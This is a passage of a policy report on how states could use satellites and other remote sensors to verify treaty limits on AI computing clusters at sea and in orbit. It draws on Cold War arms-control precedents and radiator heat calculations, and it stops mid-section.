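# Detecting Large Computing Facilities at Sea and in Orbit by National Technical Means

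## What there is to detect at sea and in orbit

National technical means (NTM) are a state's own remote sensors for checking whether other states are keeping a treaty. They can include imaging satellites, radars, telescopes and stations that intercept signals, provided they work without entering the other state's territory or facilities. The phrase dates from 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union used it in their first agreements limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences. States could use the same sensors to check compliance with a treaty limiting computing power for artificial intelligence. Some of the computers covered by that treaty might be on ships, on the seabed or on satellites.

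Large AI models run on specialised chips, and training one takes thousands of these chips working together. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked to work together, whether in one building or across linked ships or satellites. Engineers usually give a cluster's size as IT power, the electrical power its computing equipment draws, in kilowatts, megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). The whole site draws more because pumps, fans and transformers also use electricity. IT power is a proxy for computing capacity, which is what would matter for a treaty. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so converting megawatts to computing capacity is a separate step.

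On land, an inspector with a right of access can drive to a data centre and look at the chips. A ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea lets other states board it without consent in only a few cases, such as suspected piracy. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 opens stations on the Moon to visitors from other states, but it has no such rule for satellites in orbit, and there is no practical way to visit thousands of them. If inspectors could check a limit on computing only on land, a state might build beyond it at sea or in orbit.

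Companies are already building data centres at sea and planning them for orbit, for reasons unrelated to treaties. TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) links the push offshore to residents' objections to the power and water that data centres on land consume. If offshore and orbital clusters become ordinary, a limit has to count them even when nobody is hiding anything. It is doubtful that a cheating state would choose either place, since both are expensive and a tunnel or a nondescript factory might serve better.

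### At sea

Chinese companies already run data centres under the sea. HiCloud Technology launched a commercial one in Hainan in 2023, and has since built the Lingang centre off Shanghai with the state-owned China Communications Construction. The Lingang centre takes its electricity directly from an offshore wind farm. Ammon News' *World's first wind-powered underwater datacentre starts operating in China* (2026), a reprint of a Guardian report, reports that it is 10 metres below the surface and more than 10 km from the coast, with a capacity of 24 MW.

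The 24 MW figure is the planned total for two phases. The phase that Zhang (2026), in *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai*, reported as running in February has a capacity of only 2.3 MW. The original agreement, described in the Shanghai government's *World's first wind-powered commercial underwater data center project launched in Shanghai* (2025), was for a 2.3 MW demonstration facility followed by a larger phase. China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) dates the official start of operations to May and still calls the site a demonstration project. The safest assumption for December 2026 is that 2.3 MW is installed and the rest is still planned.

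Much of Lingang is also in plain view, although it is called "undersea". Zhang lists the first phase as one vertical data module under the sea, a rebuilt control centre onshore and two 35-kilovolt main submarine cables. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, describes the module as a cylinder and mentions welders working inside a shell 14 metres across. The structure also has steel piles, a supporting frame like those used for oil platforms, and an upper block, which on offshore structures normally stands clear of the waves. According to the Lin-gang Special Area's *World's first underwater data center drives sustainable computing* (2026), the modules stand next to wind turbines, between two phases of the wind farm. An analyst could look for all of these features when searching for a similar facility. The site is also close enough to shore that foreign inspectors would need China's permission, just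 as they would on land.

Panthalassa, a startup in Portland, Oregon, has built a computing vessel designed to operate alone at sea without a cable. The steel vessel, Ocean 3, is 170 feet (52 metres) long and 25 feet (8 metres) wide and carries graphics processors. Waves push seawater up a pipe into a reservoir, and the water spins a turbine on its way out. The vessel steers itself without a propeller or anchor and sends its data by satellite. The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reported on 4 December 2026 that Ocean 3 had reached its last stop before heading out to sea, so it has not yet started work. It will generate about 30 kilowatts. Panthalassa plans a commercial successor, Ocean 4, for 2027, which should generate about 200 kilowatts.

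Mocean Energy, a Scottish developer, has a similar idea at a larger scale. TechSpot reports that its trial unit produced about 10 kilowatts during 13 months at sea, ending in 2024. The company now wants to build floats that each supply 500 kilowatts from waves and sunlight, grouped in clusters of up to 100 megawatts. Its chief executive, Cameron McNatt, told the Wall Street Journal that the floats "would basically be invisible". He meant from land, which has little bearing on whether a satellite could detect them.

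The big floating data centres are still plans. *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026) describes very different offshore approaches, from 30 MW modular barges to 200 MW concepts, by Seatrium, Mocean, Atomarine, and the South Korean shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries with its partner Mousterian Corporation. Two further proposals in TechSpot's survey show how much the outward form could vary. Japan's Mitsui O.S.K. Lines wants to moor a data centre ship in port and power it from shore or from a separate vessel alongside. DeepGreen Holdings, in Massachusetts, has applied for permits to study tidal-powered data centres on the seabed off Maine and Alaska.

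### In orbit

The largest plan by far is SpaceX's Starmind. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses radio use, to authorise up to one million satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists the requested altitudes as 500 to 2,000 km. On 25 November the agency granted part of the application and deferred the rest. The licence covers six orbital shells between 500 and 1,002 km. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the length of each satellite as 70 to 75 metres.

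The FCC order sets loose deadlines: one satellite by 25 November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). For now, Starmind is only a licence and a design. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) notes that the order does not show that any Starmind satellite is operating, and SpaceX hopes to begin producing them in quantity in late 2027 at the earliest.

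SpaceX's *Starmind* page describes a design for the first satellite model, AI1, with an average computing load of 120 kilowatts, a peak of 150, a width of 70 metres and a height of 20. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* compares that load with a single cabinet of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which draws around 140 kilowatts on the ground. Most of the satellite's span therefore powers and cools the equivalent of one cabinet. Quartz (2026) reports solar panels rated at 150 kilowatts in total and 250 watts per square metre, which implies an area of 600 square metres.

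SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) gives a sample layout that divides 998,240 satellites almost evenly between orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator and sun-synchronous orbits. The sun-synchronous orbits cross the poles and can keep a satellite in nearly constant sunlight. Traffic would travel almost entirely by laser, with radio as a backup. The company already publishes the predicted positions of all its satellites and promises to do the same for these, so Starmind would be about as easy to find as an object in orbit can be. It is still useful for thinking about verification, because a state that wanted computers in orbit without publishing anything about them would face the same engineering problems.

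It is disputed how many of the million satellites will ever fly. Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, expects a pilot fleet at most. Canales once worked for Viasat, which petitioned against the licence, but the launch arithmetic is easy to check. SpaceX's optimistic figure is 70 kilowatts of computing per ton of satellite, so 1 GW weighs about 14,300 tons. If each flight of Starship, the company's largest rocket, lifts 100 tons, launching 1 GW would take 143 flights. That is nearly all of the roughly 145 Starship launches a year that Canales counts as approved or cleared across three sites. Starship has so far reached orbit twice. Canales also cites four independent cost models, which estimate that computing in orbit costs about one and a half to more than three times as much as the same capacity on the ground.

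Smith cites a list of nine firms planning orbital data centres, from the Secure World Foundation, which studies the sustainable use of space. Five of the firms are American and need FCC approval, which only SpaceX has so far.

### Power in, heat out

In every one of these designs, the waste heat is effectively equal to the electricity used, because a computer does no mechanical work and makes no fuel. The heat must be removed as fast as it is produced, or the chips fail. Laser links and radio antennas send some energy away as light and radio waves, but only watts or perhaps hundreds of watts, compared with a hundred thousand or more for the computers.

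A builder who wants to hide a cluster can therefore move its heat and spread it out, but cannot get rid of it. Storing the heat fails quickly, because a 100 MW cluster gives off 8.6 trillion joules a day, enough to melt about 26,000 tonnes of ice. Diluting it works better. The same cluster could warm 2.4 cubic metres of seawater per second by 10°C, or it could pump ten times as much water and warm it by 1°C, which would make the plume fainter but leave the total heat unchanged.

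In a vacuum, a satellite can shed heat only as infrared light, as Tom's Hardware explains, so an AI1 satellite carries up to 110 square metres of radiator panels that glow in the infrared.

Every way of powering a facility also requires equipment of a certain size. At sea, the electricity has to come through a cable or from fuel, a reactor, wind, waves or sun. If the ship burns fuel, its generators add their own waste heat to that of the computers. In orbit, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so even a perfect solar panel would have to cover 74 square metres to produce 100 kilowatts. At AI1's rating, the panels would cover 400 square metres. A nuclear reactor could replace them, but it would turn only part of its heat into electricity and would need larger radiators to shed the rest.

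This argument guarantees that a signal exists, but not that anyone can pick it out. Sunlight heats whole square kilometres of sea surface, and a large container ship's engine produces tens of megawatts with no AI chips on board. Heat also reveals activity but little about how many chips a facility holds, because idle chips stay cool and a cluster running at a tenth of its full power looks like a much smaller one.

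### Noticing, recognising, measuring

Checking a limit on computing involves detection (noticing that an object is there), identification (establishing that it is a computing facility), and sizing (estimating its capacity). A method can do well at one of these tasks and fail at the next, so confusing them makes remote sensing sound far better or far worse than it is.

A radar satellite might detect a 52-metre steel vessel like Ocean 3 in open water, but the echo would look much like that of a fishing boat, so an analyst could not identify the vessel from it. Space surveillance can find and measure a satellite with 400 square metres of solar panel, and the panel area sets an upper limit on the satellite's power. But a powerful communications or radar satellite might need panels as large, so an analyst could not tell from their size what the satellite is for. By contrast, Lingang's purpose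 and location are public, but press reports of its capacity differ by a factor of ten.

Chips form a cluster when a network connects them. A thousand satellites working as one machine to train one model could look identical from a distance to a thousand satellites working as small, separate servers that answer unrelated questions. The difference would matter for a treaty that capped the size of a cluster, but not for one that banned all computing above some size per satellite.

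### Two reference cases

To make the detection methods comparable, this report applies them to two hypothetical facilities. The one at sea has 100 MW of IT power, which matches the largest cluster Mocean envisions and falls within Chernicoff's range of 30 to 200 MW, but is more than forty times what Lingang's first phase provides. The one in orbit is a satellite with 100 kW of IT power, so 1,000 of them would match the installation at sea and 10,000 would provide 1 GW. SpaceX's figure for AI1 is slightly higher, at 120 kW on average, so about 8,300 of those would provide 1 GW.

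A computing facility at sea could be one large hull or a fleet. The table shows how many units of each design would add up to 100 MW. For the wave-powered vessels, this counts the power they generate, so the computers on board would get a little less.

| Design | Power of one unit | Units for 100 MW | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingang, first phase | 2.3 MW | 44 | Operating |
| Panthalassa Ocean 3 | about 30 kW | about 3,300 | Complete, about to go to sea |
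| Panthalassa Ocean 4 | about 200 kW | 500 | Plan for 2027 |
| Mocean float | 500 kW | 200 | Plan, after a 10 kW trial |
| SpaceX AI1 | 120 kW on average | about 830 | Plan, with a US licence |

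## How arms control treaties have relied on national technical means

During the 1950s and 1960s, American negotiators usually asked for inspectors in the Soviet Union, and Soviet negotiators usually refused because they saw inspection as spying. Photographic satellites, which the United States began operating in 1960 and the Soviet Union in 1962, gave both governments a way to check compliance without inspectors. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reprints a State Department history, mentions intensive research into verifying agreements without access to the other side's territory.

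On 26 May 1972, President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed two agreements that depended on this research and did not allow on-site inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of launchers for these missiles for five years.

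*Constant Vigilance?*, a 2023 study by Azcárate Ortega, Cesari and Revill for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, divides verification into collecting data, analysing the data and judging whether a state is complying. National technical means are one way to collect the data, and the judgement is always partly political. The usual standard is that verification should reveal significant violations before they threaten anyone's security, so a treaty can tolerate some small-scale cheating.

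### Article XII of the ABM Treaty

Article XII has three short paragraphs, and later treaties copied them almost word for word. Drafts of AI agreements have borrowed from them too.

Under paragraph 1, in the text held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, each side "shall use national technical means of verification at its disposal". Each government therefore relies on its own equipment and has no duty to share what it finds. The treaty does not define or list these means. This was convenient because the US government did not publicly admit to having photographic satellites until President Carter did so in October 1978. It also allowed the parties to use new kinds of sensor without amending the treaty.

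The only condition in Paragraph 1 is that the means be consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law". Flying a spy plane over another country without permission, as the United States did with its U-2 aircraft until Soviet forces shot one down in 1960, would violate this condition. Satellites meet it, as do ships in international waters and aircraft in international airspace. A state could therefore bring its sensors very close to a computing facility on the high seas without violating the condition.

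Paragraph 2 forbids each side to interfere with the other's NTM. The Department of State's letter sending the treaty to Nixon (1972) gives interference with a verification satellite in orbit as an example. So the two governments promised to leave each other's spy satellites alone at a time when neither would discuss its own in public. The promise binds only the parties and covers only means that satisfy paragraph 1.

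Paragraph 3 forbids "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", but does not require either side to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep it, but the other side could object to a new roof over work previously done in the open.

That exception for normal practice would leave little of the rule in force if it were applied to computing. Data centres have always had roofs, and satellites have always carried their chips inside their bodies. A state could hide every chip it owned without departing from normal practice, so a treaty on computing would need to specify what has to stay visible.

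The ABM Treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission, in which the two sides could discuss suspicious activity in private. The Department of State expected one government to raise a question based on what its sensors had found and the other to supply information that might clear it up, although doing so was voluntary.

### Limits written around what satellites could count

SALT I limited missile launchers but not missiles. The launcher for a land-based missile was normally a silo, a concrete-lined shaft with a heavy door. Building one took many months and left roads, fences and heaps of earth that a satellite could photograph. Missiles were shipped from factories by rail and could be stored in sheds, where satellites could not count them. SALT I therefore left both sides free to build spare missiles.

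When SALT I was signed, according to the Department of State, the United States had 1,054 operational land-based launchers and the Soviet Union had "about 1,618", including those under construction. The Soviet figure was an American estimate, but the treaty didn't need an agreed count. It banned new construction, and excavation for a new launcher was easier to detect than an error in a total.

The negotiators tied other rules to visible events in the same way. Either side could replace old launchers with new ones on submarines, up to a ceiling, but had to start dismantling the old launchers by the time the new submarine began sea trials. The other side could see when a submarine left its building hall for the open sea.

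By the time Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, many missiles carried MIRVs, multiple warheads that could each strike a separate target. Satellites could not show how many warheads were inside a closed silo, so the negotiators agreed on counting rules. If either side had ever tested a type of launcher with a MIRV missile, all launchers of that type counted as MIRV launchers, whatever they held.

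The American Presidency Project's text of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* counts all launchers in two areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as MIRV launchers, because the Soviet Union had put single-warhead and MIRV missiles there in silos that looked alike. The rule deliberately overcounted MIRV launchers so that nobody had to look inside a silo.

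Bombers raised a related difficulty because the same airframe could serve as a bomber, a tanker or a submarine hunter. SALT II exempted aircraft from its limits if they had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that indicated whether the aircraft could do a bomber's job. These differences had to be verifiable by NTM. A lack of bomb-bay doors might qualify, but a different coat of paint would not. The Soviet Union agreed to give such features to its 31 Myasishchev tankers, which were based on a bomber design, within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

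SALT II also tightened the rule on concealment by banning silo shelters that impeded verification. The United States had used such shelters in the 1970s while working on its Minuteman silos, and the Soviet Union had complained.

The clause on telemetry, the radio measurements a missile sends to its makers during a test flight, was much weaker. It allowed encryption except when this impeded verification, and left each side to decide when it did. The other side's listening stations could also record telemetry, which was the best evidence of a missile's launch weight and payload weight. These weights mattered because each government could develop only one new type of land-based missile, and a missile counted as new if, for example, its length, diameter, launch weight or payload weight differed by more than five per cent from that of an existing type. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms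 Issue Symbol*, published in 1985, described the pledge on encryption as "somewhat loose" and reported that Soviet engineers were encoding test-flight signals anyway. Such coding could make it impossible to tell a new missile from a modified old one.

The US Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments said they would keep to its limits, and the United States did so until 1986.

### Displays in the open and inspectors on the ground

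By the late 1980s the Soviet Union had put long-range missiles on trucks and trains. A satellite could photograph a mobile launcher, but the launcher might move before the next pass, so analysts could count it twice or miss it. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 addressed this with cooperative measures, which are obligations that make remote checking easier.

START confined mobile launchers to declared areas when they were not on exercise or otherwise dispersed. Up to seven times a year, either side could ask the other to put a selection of its mobile launchers or bombers on display. The owner had 12 hours to comply. Crews of truck-mounted missiles had to open the sliding roofs of the garages, park the launchers beside the garages or halfway out, and leave them there until 18 hours after the request. The short notice left little time to bring in launchers from elsewhere or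 to take surplus ones away.

START also banned nearly all encryption of telemetry and required both sides to exchange recordings of it. It provided 12 kinds of on-site inspection for questions that satellites could not settle, and monitors were stationed permanently outside certain missile factories to check what came out. NTM remained the basis of the system because inspectors mostly visited sites the other side had declared, and each government still had to find any undeclared sites itself.

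Nuclear safeguards that rely on declared sites can miss undeclared programmes. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine's *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) notes that Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Iraq nevertheless ran an undeclared nuclear weapons programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

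New START, which took effect in February 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, with up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at places that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile and count the warheads on its front end, which the hosts could cover so that only the number of warheads was visible. These inspections replaced the deliberate overcounting of earlier treaties with an actual count, which satellites could not have provided.

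The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor (*The ghost in the orbit*, The Space Review, 2026). Each government can still observe the other's silos by satellite, but it no longer has a treaty right to inspect what is under a missile's nose cone.

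### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The best-known violation that satellites exposed was a radar. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A large radar in the interior could track incoming warheads and guide interceptors to them, so it could serve as the basis for a nationwide defence. Such a radar took longer to build than any other part of the defence, and because it was the size of a tower block, it could not be hidden in a warehouse as interceptors could.

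The negotiators also set a size limit, the closest thing in these treaties to a cap on capacity. They defined a radar's potential as its average emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. Outside the permitted categories, neither side could deploy a phased-array radar (a type that steers its beam electronically) with a potential above three million. Radars for tracking objects in space or for use as NTM were exempt.

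*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that the Soviet Daryal radars, the type at issue, had a transmitter measuring 30 by 40 metres and a separate receiver measuring 80 by 80. With 1,200 square metres of transmitting antenna, a Daryal would reach the limit of three million watt-square-metres at an average power of 2.5 kilowatts, less than an electric oven can draw. An analyst with one good photograph of the antenna could therefore tell that the radar was over the limit without measuring its power, but its purpose was harder to establish.

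In September 1979 the Soviet government approved a plan that included a Daryal radar at Yeniseysk, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The radar was meant to close a gap in warning coverage to the north-east. According to Podvig, Soviet officials hoped to avoid conflict with the treaty by classifying the radar as a space-tracking one.

American analysts identified the radar in July 1983, nearly four years after the plan's approval. A declassified imagery report in the CIA archive lists it as one of five known large radars of its type. The Los Angeles Times blamed the delay on cloud and the long Arctic night. Cloud is a plausible cause, but the site, at about 58 degrees north, is well outside the Arctic and has more than six hours of daylight even in midwinter. Perhaps few people were looking there. High-resolution cameras covered only a small part of the Soviet Union on each pass, and the treaty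 gave analysts a reason to search for such radars along the borders.

Once the radar had been found, imagery plainly showed two of the violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) puts the radar more than 465 miles (750 km) from the nearest border, facing across 2,500 miles (4,000 km) of Soviet territory. The CIA report also compared the tilt of the radar's antennas with that of similar radars. Tilt can indicate a radar's purpose, since an antenna for watching satellites overhead would normally tilt further back than one for spotting missiles near the horizon.

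The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, though some officials privately knew otherwise. In a December 1986 note, which George Washington University has published, the Communist Party official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland.

A visit did less to settle the matter than the photographs had. In September 1987 a delegation from the US Congress spent four hours at the unfinished site. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say*, its members concluded that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time". The building had no working electronics, so they could judge little about its function. The rule on location and direction could be applied without observing that function, provided one accepted that this was an early-warning radar.

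Political pressure ended the dispute. In the United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the Reagan administration said it had been asking for the radar's removal for more than five years and refused to conclude any further strategic arms agreement while the radar stood. Construction had stopped in October 1987. On 23 October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", openly violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported the following May that demolition had begun.

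Six years and three months passed between the first sighting of the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Soviet admission. The United States could safely wait because the radar never operated, so the case counts as a success, though slow construction had a lot to do with it. The Moscow Times (2013) reported that Russia was by then assembling radars from container-sized modules in 12 to 18 months, compared with five to nine years previously. If Krasnoyarsk had been built that quickly, it could have been operating for two years or more before anyone noticed it.

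### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, a few weeks before the ABM Treaty. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections and had no article on NTM. A state that suspected another of cheating could consult with that state or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

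The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s, which also made vaccines and other medical products. The programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. One of its plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, had 20,000-litre fermenters for growing anthrax bacteria.

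Satellites could easily photograph such plants. But a fermenter works in much the same way whether it is making anthrax, antibiotics or a bacterial pesticide, and all three kinds of factory have similar halls, pipes, power lines and cooling equipment when seen from above. Guards and fences were weak evidence because the country guarded so many sites. Imagery could raise suspicion about a particular site, but it could not show whether the site was breaking the convention or how much it was making.

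In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The following year, the United States publicly raised the possibility that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation credible. Even after a fatal accident, outsiders could not settle the question from a distance, and the argument lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then went to the city and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

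Western governments learned the scale of the programme from human sources. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, the same month Shevardnadze admitted to the radar. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious, but their hosts gave innocent explanations for much of what they saw.

### What made an object verifiable

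NTM worked well for objects that were large, distinctive, slow to build and hard to move. An object's size made it easy to detect, and its distinctive features let analysts identify it. Slow construction gave them time to find it before it was finished, and because it was hard to move, they could count it once and check it again later.

| Object | Large | Slow to build | Distinctive | Hard to move | How treaties dealt with it |
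|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Counting by satellite |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a type | Yes | Rules on location and direction |
| Missile submarine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but it returns to port | Counting from sea trials onward |
| Mobile missile launcher | Fairly | No | Yes, when in the open | No | Displays and inspections |
| Warhead on a missile | No | No | No, under a nose cone | No | Counting rules, later inspections |
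| Biological weapons plant | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No verification |

The biological weapons plants had three of the four properties and still escaped identification, so having most of the properties is not always enough. Without a distinctive outward sign, an object's size and slow construction only help analysts find another building of unknown purpose. Mobility is a less serious problem, and START managed it through declared areas and displays because a launcher was easy to recognise in the open.

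A 100 MW data centre in a single hull would be large, and a shipyard would probably need many months to build it. It would likely be hard to identify, though, because a barge full of chips could look like a barge full of something else. If the same capacity were spread over 500 wave-powered vessels of the kind Panthalassa plans, each would be small and self-propelled, and a yard could build them in series. But a large fleet of identical, unusual vessels might be easier to recognise than one ordinary hull.

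Satellites are distinctive in a different way, because each has to carry its solar panels and radiators in the open. They cannot move far without a change in orbit that other states can track. But computing capacity in orbit could grow quickly. At the satellite weight SpaceX expects, one 100-ton Starship load would add 7 MW, or 70 of the 100 kW reference satellites. Building a fleet could still take years, but the owner could use each batch as soon as it was in orbit and running, whereas the unfinished radar was harmless until the last stage of construction.

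Counting silos gave a usable measure of force because each silo held one missile at a time, but counting hulls or satellites does not show how many chips they carry. The ABM Treaty's formula for radars is a closer parallel, since it combined two physical quantities into a measure of capacity, but analysts could estimate both quantities from outside.

### Treaties for the seabed and for orbit

Two treaties already cover verification in the places where these clusters might be. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor, along with structures specifically designed to store, test or launch them. Under Article III, each party may verify other parties' seabed activities "through observation", as long as it does not interfere with them. It can use its own means or ask for help from another party or the United Nations.

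This right applies only beyond 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the baseline along the coast. The Lingang data centre is reportedly just over 10 km offshore, so a similar rule would probably not cover it.

Observers also may not open anything. A party that still has reasonable doubts must consult the state responsible. If the doubts persist, the states concerned must cooperate on further procedures "as may be agreed", which can include inspection. Because these procedures require agreement, the owner can refuse an inspection. The complaining state can then take the matter to the Security Council. But if nobody can identify an object's owner, a party may inspect it after making inquiries in the region and inviting the coastal states and others to take part. This rule would be a useful precedent for an unmarked computing module in international waters.

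SALT II would have gone further than the Seabed Treaty by banning fixed missile launchers on the whole seabed, including the coastal zone, and on the beds of inland waters. It relied on NTM for verification. Neither ban has been tested much, because seabed missiles had few advantages over submarines. The absence of known violations is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have detected one.

The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but does not provide for inspecting satellites. Article X lets states ask to observe launches, but the launching state decides whether to agree. Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, traces the lack of inspection to a decision by President Kennedy. In 1962 a committee of officials unanimously advised Kennedy to oppose any ban on weapons in space because, they argued, the United States could not detect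 a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit. Defence officials also feared that foreign inspectors near American spacecraft would learn too much about the new spy satellites.

Kennedy rejected the advice, judging that the alternative to an imperfect ban was no ban. He asked what national sensors could do instead of inspectors. In September 1963 an American official privately told a Soviet diplomat that Washington would not insist on inspection, and the Soviet foreign minister soon proposed a ban publicly. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a ban that October, and its wording later became part of the 1967 treaty.

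The United States designed a system, Program 922, that would have sent a non-nuclear interceptor close to a satellite to examine it. Planners considered fitting the interceptor with detectors for nuclear material. The system never flew a test mission, because the Vietnam War changed the government's spending priorities. The United States had no way to look inside a satellite when the treaty came into force, although it had ways to destroy one.

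One of Kennedy's advisers said there would be reason to worry if 100 to 500 objects appeared in orbit. Porteous puts the number of tracked objects in 2025 at more than 48,600, and the treaty's provisions have not changed.

The officials who doubted that anyone could verify the ban were thinking of a warhead, which is small and can sit inside a satellite for years without drawing much power. A working computer is harder to hide because it gives off waste heat. Scientists who later proposed banning nuclear reactors from orbit also relied on waste heat for verification, since a running reactor is hot enough for infrared sensors to detect.

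## Waste heat from a computing satellite

A satellite has no air or water around it to carry heat away, so heat from its chips has to flow through pipes and metal to an outside panel and leave as infrared light. In principle, a satellite could boil stored water and vent the steam, but shedding 100 kW that way would use 3 to 4 tonnes of water a day. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, attributes about a third of an orbital data centre's operating costs to removing heat.

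### Sizing the radiator

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a warm surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

Here P is the power in watts, A is the area in square metres and T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε is the ratio of the radiation the surface emits to that of a perfect radiator, or black body, at the same temperature. Good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.

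A surface at 330 K (57°C) with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates about 605 watts per square metre, so a satellite needs 165 square metres of surface to radiate 100 kW. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so a panel of about 83 square metres is enough, which is a square a little over 9 metres on a side. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the area needed is very sensitive to temperature. At 350 K the satellite would need only 65 square metres of panel, and at 290 K it would need 139.

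A hotter radiator can be smaller and lighter, but the chips limit how hot it can run. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, points out that a radiator at 350 K is at 77°C, and the chips must be hotter than that for heat to flow through their packaging and the coolant to the panel. Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026), in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, estimate that coolant warmer than about 60°C (333 K) would force Nvidia's Rubin processors to slow down. A computing satellite's radiators will therefore probably run between 290 and 350 K, about the same temperature as an ordinary satellite in sunlight.

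A panel of 83 square metres is large enough only if it absorbs no heat. Near the Earth it absorbs some direct sunlight, sunlight reflected from clouds and infrared radiation from the Earth. By Turyshev's formula, a panel that absorbs a fifth as much heat as it emits has to be 25 per cent larger, or about 103 square metres here. If it absorbs two-fifths as much, it needs about 138 square metres. Designers therefore turn radiators edge-on to the Sun and try to keep them from facing the Earth.

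The radiators also have to remove heat from equipment other than the chips. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists power conversion, coolant pumps, steering and communications among the other loads, and nearly all the power they use ends up as heat. Turyshev's reference design allows for overheads and absorbed heat, and has 2,500 square metres of radiating surface for 1 MW of IT power. Scaled down to 100 kW, that is 250 square metres of radiating surface, or a two-sided panel with an area of 125 square metres per face.

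SpaceX's figures for its AI1 satellite fit this arithmetic. Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*, published in July 2026, gives 110 square metres of liquid radiators with redundant pumped loops. If that is the area of one face and both faces radiate, the average computing load of 120 kW would heat the panels to about 322 K, and the peak of 150 kW to about 340 K. If the 110 square metres included both faces, the average load would heat them to about 382 K (109°C). That is too hot for the chips, so SpaceX presumably counted only one face of each panel.

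### The proposed ban on reactors in orbit

The idea of checking a treaty by measuring satellites' waste heat comes from the late 1980s. By then the Soviet Union had launched at least 33 radar satellites, powered by small nuclear reactors, to track American naval forces from about 250 km up. One of them, Cosmos 954, fell in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. President Carter then proposed a ban on reactors in orbit, but the Soviet Union did not accept it. Ten years later the United States was designing a much larger reactor, the SP-100, mainly for the Reagan administration's planned missile defences in space.

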